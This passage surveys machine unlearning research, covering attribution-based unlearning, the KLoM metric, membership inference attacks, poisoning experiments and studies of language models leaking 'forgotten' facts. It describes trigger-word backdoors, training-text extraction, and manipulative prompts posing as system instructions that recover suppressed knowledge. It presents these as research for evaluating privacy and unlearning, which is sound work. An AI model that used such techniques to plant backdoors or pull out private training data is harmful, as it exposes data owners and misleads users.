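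When the researchers counted only each example's effect on itself and ignored its effect on similar photographs, the method still worked for randomly chosen forget sets but did much worse on sets of related images. Real requests are more likely to involve related data, such as all the photographs from one person.

### Measuring the match

Georgiev and colleagues also introduced a measure called KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". A margin is a score for how strongly a model favours the correct label. To calculate KLoM, they trained 100 models without the forget set, and another 100 on all the data before applying the unlearning method to each. For every example x, they sorted the margins of each group into 20 bins and compared the two histograms:

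$$\text{KLoM}(x)=\sum_{b}P_x(b)\,\log\frac{P_x(b)}{Q_x(b)}$$

P is the share of retrained models in bin b, and Q is the share of unlearned models in the same bin. A score of 0 means the histograms match, and the maximum is about 12. If the retrained models split evenly between two bins and the unlearned models split 90 to 10, the score is about 0.51.

An earlier test, U-LiRA, uses membership inference to check whether an attacker can tell examples that a model has unlearned from examples it never saw. A method that destroys the model passes this test, because a useless model responds to both kinds of example in the same way. KLoM avoids this problem by comparing the unlearned model directly with retrained ones.

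The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. With the oracle's true predictions, fine-tuning closely matched full retraining with less than 5% of the computation, while retraining for a shorter time needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. With estimated predictions, the method did nearly as well and beat all the earlier fine-tuning methods, which often scored worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

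The researchers also reported the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models after unlearning, using the settings that gave each method its best score on the forget set:

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Retraining | Attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| 100 similar images | 88.1% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| 500 images from two groups of similar images | 10.9% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 89.9% |

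In the last row, gradient ascent left the model barely more accurate than guessing among ten labels. The attribution method's models stayed accurate, but they were consistently more accurate than retrained models, which suggests that the two are not quite the same.

The match was also weaker on the remaining data in Living-17. The researchers suspected that the original models had overfitted, meaning they had learned quirks of their training images. When the researchers trained new models on randomly cropped and flipped images, which reduces overfitting, the 95th-percentile KLoM score on that data fell from 2.88 to 0.62.

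KLoM also depends on which examples the tester checks. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught models made-up facts and found that judging unlearning methods by how well they match a retrained model on a set of test questions can favour methods that still retain the knowledge elsewhere. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues instead seek a formal guarantee by adding noise while fine-tuning on the remaining data.

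### The cost of attribution

The main objection to the attribution method is that it replaces one retraining with thousands. The main results used 20,000 models, and the figure of less than 5% excludes the compute needed to train them.

Georgiev and colleagues answered that a company has to do the computation only once and can use it for many deletion requests. They also found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning. Another attribution method, TRAK, took about a thousandth of the computation of the full version. Its results were worse, but still better than those of earlier unlearning methods.

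Training on half the data takes about half the compute of full training, so training 20,000 models takes about as much as 10,000 full retrainings. By a rough calculation, a company that would otherwise retrain for every request would break even after about 10,500 requests, or after about 530 with 1,000 models and about 10 with TRAK. A company that handles requests in batches would retrain less often, so it would need more requests to break even.

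This answer is plausible but untested, because Georgiev and colleagues tried only one deletion request at a time. They warned that after many updates the model might drift so far that the attributions would need recalculating. They also tested only image classifiers with few labels. A language model's output can be any of many thousands of words, and estimating contributions to each would take far more computation.

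Others have since connected attribution and unlearning in different ways. According to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), most unlearning methods with proven guarantees now use attribution to estimate the retrained model and then add noise to hide the error, so more accurate attribution reduces the noise needed. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a language model to lower an attribution score, which estimates how likely it is that a data owner's material influenced a response. The method uses a classifier to approximate the score with less computation, though the paper notes that the classifier may be inaccurate.

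### In-context unlearning

*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) leaves the model unchanged. For text classification, it puts the example to be forgotten into the language model's prompt with the wrong label, alongside correctly labeled examples. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) argues that producing wrong answers is not true forgetting. The approach also keeps the original parameters, so it can't help if someone else obtains them or writes the prompt.

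### Checking someone else's attributions

Data attribution could also determine how much a company pays the people who supply its training data. Few of those people could afford to calculate the scores themselves, so they would have to trust the company. Karchmer and colleagues, including Neel, consider a company that calculates the correct scores, divides them by two and pays everyone half of what it owes them.

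A data owner can check the scores by training some models on random subsets of the data and measuring how well the scores predict the models' outputs. This takes few models, but it can miss the fraud because the owner doesn't know how accurate the best possible scores would be. Suppose the outputs have a variance of 1 and the correct scores explain 20% of it, leaving an average squared error of 0.80. Halving the scores raises the error only to 0.85. An owner who sees an error of 0.85 can't tell whether the company cheated or the model is hard to predict. A company could also slightly raise the scores of suppliers it favours, with little effect on the error.

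Karchmer and colleagues therefore check how far the scores are from the best possible ones:

$$\text{error of the company's scores}-\text{error of the best scores}\le\varepsilon$$

The owner needs to know the lowest possible error without calculating the scores that achieve it. An algorithm by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues can estimate this error, but the number of models the owner must train grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the gap the owner is willing to tolerate, not a privacy parameter.

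The new protocol reduces this to 1/ε² by moving some of the work to the company. The owner sends the company one message, receives one back, and then spot-checks the company's work instead of repeating all of it. If both sides follow the protocol, the owner very probably gets scores within ε of the best. If the company cheats, the owner very probably either detects it or still gets scores that are nearly the best, however much computing power the company has.

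The number of models the owner has to retrain doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but it can still be large. Catching the fraud in the example above requires an ε below 0.05, which makes 1/ε² more than 400, before counting any constant factors. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000, about as many models as some companies would train to calculate the scores in the first place. Retraining each model also takes more computation when the dataset is larger.

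The owner also needs the training data to retrain a model, and a company may refuse to share it for commercial or privacy reasons. An honest company that uses a less compute-intensive approximation, such as TRAK, could fail the check if the owner sets ε too low. The protocol is therefore better suited to a well-funded auditor acting for many data owners than to one person checking a payment.

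## What trained models retain, and Neel's views on unlearning policy

Since 2022 Neel has co-written several papers on how much a trained model reveals about its training data. Most of them use membership inference, which attempts to determine whether a given example was in that data. The answer can reveal sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis.

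The test works because training lowers the loss on the training examples, often by more than it lowers the loss on similar new ones. The simplest attack labels every example with a loss below some cutoff a "member" of the training data. A higher cutoff catches more members but misidentifies more non-members, so researchers often report the share of members caught when the attack misidentifies only 1% of non-members. Random guessing would catch 1% of members at that error rate. Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random member as more likely to be in the training data than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

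### Three attacks

In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022), Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel studied what a lender reveals about its model's training data when it tells a rejected applicant what to change. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples, so a rejected applicant whose record was in the training data may need a bigger change than one whose record was not.

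The attacker in this paper sees one applicant's record and one piece of advice, but cannot query the model. The attacker also knows how the lender trains its models and has other data from the same population. In the stronger version of the attack, they use that data to train "shadow" models, which show how big a change to expect for people outside the training data.

The researchers attacked small neural networks, each trained on 5,000 records about income, home equity credit or diabetes patients. The best attack identified 5.1% of members on the credit data at a 1% false positive rate. On the other two datasets, no attack identified more than 1.6%. In the best result, members needed smaller changes than non-members, the opposite of what the original reasoning predicted. A generative model had produced the advice in that case, and the outputs of such models tend to resemble their training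 data. The researchers reversed the attack's rule to fit this result, and a real attacker would have to know to do the same.

They also proved that differentially private advice limits any attacker's accuracy. At ε = 0.1, that accuracy, averaged over members and non-members, can't exceed about 54.8%. However, privacy could make the model less accurate and the advice harder to follow.

The next two papers attacked language models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MoPe*, assumed that the attacker has the model's parameters. The attack adds a little random noise ν to all of them and measures how much the loss on a text x rises on average:

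$$\text{MoPe}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\bigl[\ell(\theta+\nu,x)-\ell(\theta,x)\bigr]$$

Noise is equally likely to push the parameters up or down any slope, so the slope's effect averages out and the score mostly reflects how sharply the loss curves. The researchers expected it to curve more sharply for training texts. They tested the attack on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On the 410-million-parameter model, the attack had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.51 for the simple loss attack. On the largest model, both attacks were close to chance.

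Some training texts had an ordinary loss but a high MoPe score, so Li and colleagues warned against treating an ordinary loss as evidence that a model has forgotten a text.

*Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers a better-informed attacker, who has the model's parameters, 10,000 texts known to be in the training data and 10,000 known not to be. The attacker trains a small neural network to distinguish the two groups by the size of the model's gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to changes in the parameters. On a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the attack identified 22% of training texts at a false positive rate of 0.5%, compared with 0.25% for the loss attack.

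The paper also found that models a company has fine-tuned on its own data are much easier to attack. The attacker only needs to query the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the losses. This almost perfectly identified which examples were in the fine-tuning data, even after a single pass through it.

The researchers then tried to extract the text itself. They fine-tuned five Pythia and Llama models on 1,000 passages and gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage. They generated 20 continuations and picked the one whose loss had fallen most. It matched the next 50 tokens exactly less than 1% of the time after one pass through the data, 47% to 62% after three passes, depending on the model, and 80% to 90% after four.

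### Cleaner tests of language models

Both language-model papers compared Pythia's training texts with a held-out set from the same collection, the Pile. In *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers later explained that this comparison was flawed because Pythia's developers had removed duplicates from the training texts but not from the held-out ones. The two sets therefore differ in ways unrelated to what the model remembers, and an attack can score well by detecting those differences.

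Other tests had a more obvious version of this problem. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, caught 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate. *SoK* (2024), a review by Matthieu Meeus and colleagues, warned that attacks in such tests may detect changes in language over time instead of membership.

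For *CheckMIABench*, Wang and colleagues took a copy of each Pythia model from partway through training and compared texts it had already trained on with texts that came soon afterwards in the training order. The developers had shuffled the texts, so the two sets differed systematically only in whether the model had trained on them. None of the six attacks they tested, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, had an AUC significantly above 0.5. MoPe's AUC on the 410-million-parameter model was 0.504, down from 0.65 in the original test. That original result was probably due mostly to a mismatch between its two sets of texts.

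*CheckMIABench* did not retest the gradient attack from *Pandora's White-Box*. That attack learned from 10,000 labelled texts of each kind and could easily have learned the mismatch too, so its 22% figure is doubtful until someone repeats the test on clean data. The extraction results are more reliable, because a model that reproduces 50 tokens exactly has clearly retained them.

Failed attacks don't prove that a model is private either. Wang and colleagues cite a stronger attack that works on pretrained language models, but they didn't have the resources to test it because it requires training many reference models. If an attack can't detect a text before unlearning, its failure to detect the text afterwards is no evidence that unlearning worked.

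### Poisoned data as a test of unlearning

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) used a more demanding check. Neel was one of its three senior authors, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Data poisoning means corrupting some training examples to change how the trained model behaves. The researchers trained models on poisoned data, used unlearning methods to delete all the poisoned examples, and checked whether the effects of the poisoning remained, since a model retrained without those examples would show none.

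They used four kinds of poison:

- **Targeted:** small changes to training images make the model give a chosen wrong label to a particular test image.
- **Backdoor:** altered training texts teach a language model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger word, such as "Disney", appears.
- **Indiscriminate:** altered images lower the model's accuracy in general. The attacker picks a bad set of parameters and designs the changes so that training can settle there.
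- **Gaussian:** random noise added to examples has little effect on accuracy, but leaves a trace that someone with a record of the noise can look for.

The image model was ResNet-18, a standard classifier, trained on the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. The language model was a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether 25,000 film reviews from IMDb were positive or negative. In the main experiments, 1.5% of the examples were poisoned, which is 750 images or 375 reviews.

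The researchers tested eight unlearning methods:

| Method | How it changes the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the remaining data |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise added to each step |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set |
| NegGrad+ | Combines gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the remaining data |
| EUk | Resets the last k layers and trains them again |
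| CFk | Continues training the last k layers only |
| SCRUB | Trains the model to match the original on the remaining data and differ from it on the forget set |
| SSD | Weakens parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the remaining data |

Each method could use up to 10% as much computation as the original training. The researchers considered this generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

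No method removed every kind of poison. Against indiscriminate poisoning, the image models had these accuracies on test images after unlearning with the full 10%:

| | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| CFk | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| EUk | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
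| Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained model | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Gradient descent recovered 80% to 87% of the accuracy lost to the poison. CFk and EUk left the models less accurate than they were after poisoning, and gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced their accuracy to the level of random guessing among ten labels. The researchers wrote that SCRUB failed completely against this kind of poison, which seems too harsh given their own figures.

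A method's success against one type of poison didn't reliably predict its success against others. Gradient descent generally failed against targeted and Gaussian poison, even when the model's accuracy was close to a retrained model's. Results on images also didn't carry over to text. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of Gaussian and targeted poison in ResNet-18, but didn't help in the same way with GPT-2. More steps of noisy gradient descent generally removed more poison, but on the language model they also cut accuracy by 10%.

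### Why membership tests missed the failures

Most of the eight methods looked successful under a standard membership test. One reason is that the test measures only the model's behavior on the deleted examples, and poison is designed to affect other inputs. An unlearning method could raise the loss on every poisoned image to a normal level while the model still mislabels the attacker's target, which was never in the training data.

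Standard membership tests are also weak at low false positive rates. Stronger versions train hundreds of shadow models to learn what loss to expect on each example. Gaussian poison avoids that expense because the tester knows exactly what to look for. For each poisoned example, the tester calculates

$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here ξ is the noise added to the example, σ is its standard deviation, and g is the direction of change to the clean example that would raise the model's loss fastest. If the model has retained nothing about the noise, I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In poisoned models, the mean of I is above 0.

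Suppose the mean is still 0.3 after unlearning. At a 1% false positive rate, a test on one example would catch only about 2.1% of poisoned examples. But the average over 750 examples has a standard error of about 0.037, so a mean of 0.3 would be about eight standard errors above zero. Averaging over the whole forget set can therefore detect a trace that is too faint to see in one example, and it takes only one training run.

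The researchers proposed two explanations for the failures. The first is that poison moves a model's parameters further than ordinary data does, so a method with limited computation can't move them all the way back. The second is that poison moves the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, so further training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. Experiments with linear and logistic regression supported both explanations, but deep networks may behave differently. The second is also hard to reconcile with gradient descent's success against indiscriminate poison, since that method uses only clean data. Gradient descent may have restored the model's accuracy without restoring its parameters.

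These experiments gave the unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned examples, while in practice a company might find only some of them. Ordinary personal data may also be easier to remove than most poison, which attackers design to have a large effect. But the methods also failed to fully remove Gaussian poison, which is random noise without such a design, and this suggests that the design of the poison doesn't fully explain the failures. The eight methods tested did not include the attribution method from *Attribute-to-Delete*.

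*MUBox* (2025), a separate evaluation, also tested the removal of poison (backdoors and flipped labels) from ResNet-18 models. Success varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. For flipped labels, a method that pushes many parameters to zero best balanced removing the poison and keeping the model useful.

### What Neel told Axios

In January 2024, a few months before the poisoning paper, Neel discussed unlearning in Axios' *Machine forgetting*. He called retraining a "non-starter" because of its cost. He said that simple models already had unlearning methods with rigorous guarantees, but that researchers had not agreed on a best method for complex models and might never agree on one.

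He also suggested that different cases need different standards. In a copyright dispute, it might be enough to stop a model from reproducing a work word for word, even if someone could still tell that the work was in the training data. The person requesting deletion and the model's owner might negotiate the standard.

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was stricter. He said that a model does not store each fact in a single location, and that the part involved in storing one fact is also involved in storing others. In high-stakes cases, such as those with serious privacy or security risks, he advised policymakers to assume that mature unlearning technology does not yet exist.

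Neel and Lipton disagreed less than this suggests, since Neel's copyright example involved lower stakes. They differed more on whether unlearning had a clear goal. Lipton said researchers had not clearly defined what it means to unlearn something. Neel replied that they did have a working definition, under which the model should end up close to one trained without the data. He said there were also reasonable ways to measure this, including his own work on whether an attacker can tell that certain data was used in training.

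Neel's later research supports Lipton's caution. The poisoning paper concluded that unlearning methods were not yet "ready for prime time", and it showed that a failed method can pass common membership tests. The poisoning experiments use the same standard as Neel's definition, a retrained model, but they give reason to doubt his confidence in the measurements.

### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfect unlearning would not achieve much of what policymakers want from it. A version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Neel is one of 37 authors from computer science, law and policy, but not one of the eight first authors, so the argument may not match his own views in every detail.

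The group distinguishes *removal*, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, from *suppression*, which prevents certain content from appearing in its outputs. Research on generative AI often uses "unlearning" for both.

Removing training data doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing similar content. A company could delete every copyrighted image of Spider-Man and retrain its model from scratch, and the new model might still draw something that looks like Spider-Man. Generative models combine what they learn from many sources, so they can produce things that were not in their training data. For the same reason, removal can't target a general idea, such as how to make a toxic molecule. An engineer can delete a particular paper on the subject, but the knowledge may also be spread across many harmless documents.

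A filter can suppress some outputs, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and can't control what people do with the outputs it allows. An answer that is harmless in one setting may be part of a fraud in another.

The law may also require companies to delete data for reasons unrelated to a model's outputs. Under Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation, people can ask companies to delete their personal data, though whether the article applies to trained models is still disputed. The group doubts that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, but says it may help in limited ways. It recommends that policymakers adjust their expectations of what counts as a reasonable best effort.

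Neel defined unlearning in Axios as removal, but his copyright example describes suppression. His case-by-case approach is therefore compatible with the group's argument, as long as the parties agree on which one they are negotiating. The argument poses more of a problem for using his definition as a general standard, because a model could match a retrained one exactly and still produce the content someone wanted gone.

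### Newer evidence on language models

Suppression has also proved difficult. On 30 November 2026, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* described tests in which researchers recovered facts that language models had supposedly forgotten. The underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, so a model can't have learned about them elsewhere.

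The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested four fine-tuning methods and two that work through the prompt, including ICUL, the in-context method that Neel developed with Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju. When there was a lot of data to forget, the fine-tuning methods did better on standard questions. But when given manipulative prompts, models trained with those methods leaked the facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, according to 何 (2026), in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*. A model with no unlearning leaked them in 87.5%. The most effective prompts, which posed as an authority or a system instruction, succeeded 86.6% of the time on average.

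By contrast, questions in seven other languages produced leaks in only 33 of 1,116 tests. These were ordinary, unmanipulated questions, so the result doesn't show that switching languages protects a model. Another language model judged what counted as a leak. Its scores agreed closely with a standard measure of word overlap, but the researchers called the resulting success rate an imperfect signal.

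Neel suggested that blocking verbatim copying might be enough in some copyright disputes. This evidence makes that look harder to do. The Microsoft tests concerned facts rather than copying, but they suggest that a block that works on ordinary questions may fail against a determined user.

Some researchers think tests of this general kind can understate how well unlearning works. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that some evaluations add so much new information to a model that they teach it the forgotten material again. They also found that results vary considerably between tasks and that many tests rely on misleading correlations. As a result, evaluations may overstate or understate unlearning's success. Feng, Xu and colleagues recommend that testers add as little information as possible and take account of the task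 the model will perform.

The first criticism applies most directly to tests that retrain a model on part of what it forgot. In a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, attackers fine-tuned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that could not be deduced from them. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The method did not recover random birthdays that the researchers had taught the models by fine-tuning, so unlearning may sometimes remove such facts.

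Prompts can also contain hints, but these probably don't explain much of the Microsoft result. Multiple-choice questions, which normally include the right answer, were the least effective prompts, with success rates of 45% to 70%. The baseline is a more serious problem. The reported rates compare unlearned models with a model that underwent no unlearning, whereas Neel's definition requires a comparison with a retrained model, which might also produce some answers that the judge would count as leaks.

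Anthropic published a study in November 2026 that largely avoids the problem of reteaching. As 新智元 describes it, the researchers examined 23 models that had been trained to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. Some scored close to chance when asked to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Reading these probabilities doesn't change the model, so it can't have taught the model anything.

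In several of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. This step uses very little information from the original model. The researchers concluded that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without deleting it.

Feng and colleagues' first criticism barely applies to the poisoning experiments, which checked for effects such as lower accuracy or a mislabelled image without training the model on the deleted examples again. But the same unlearning method could succeed on images and fail on text in those experiments, which supports their point about variation between tasks.
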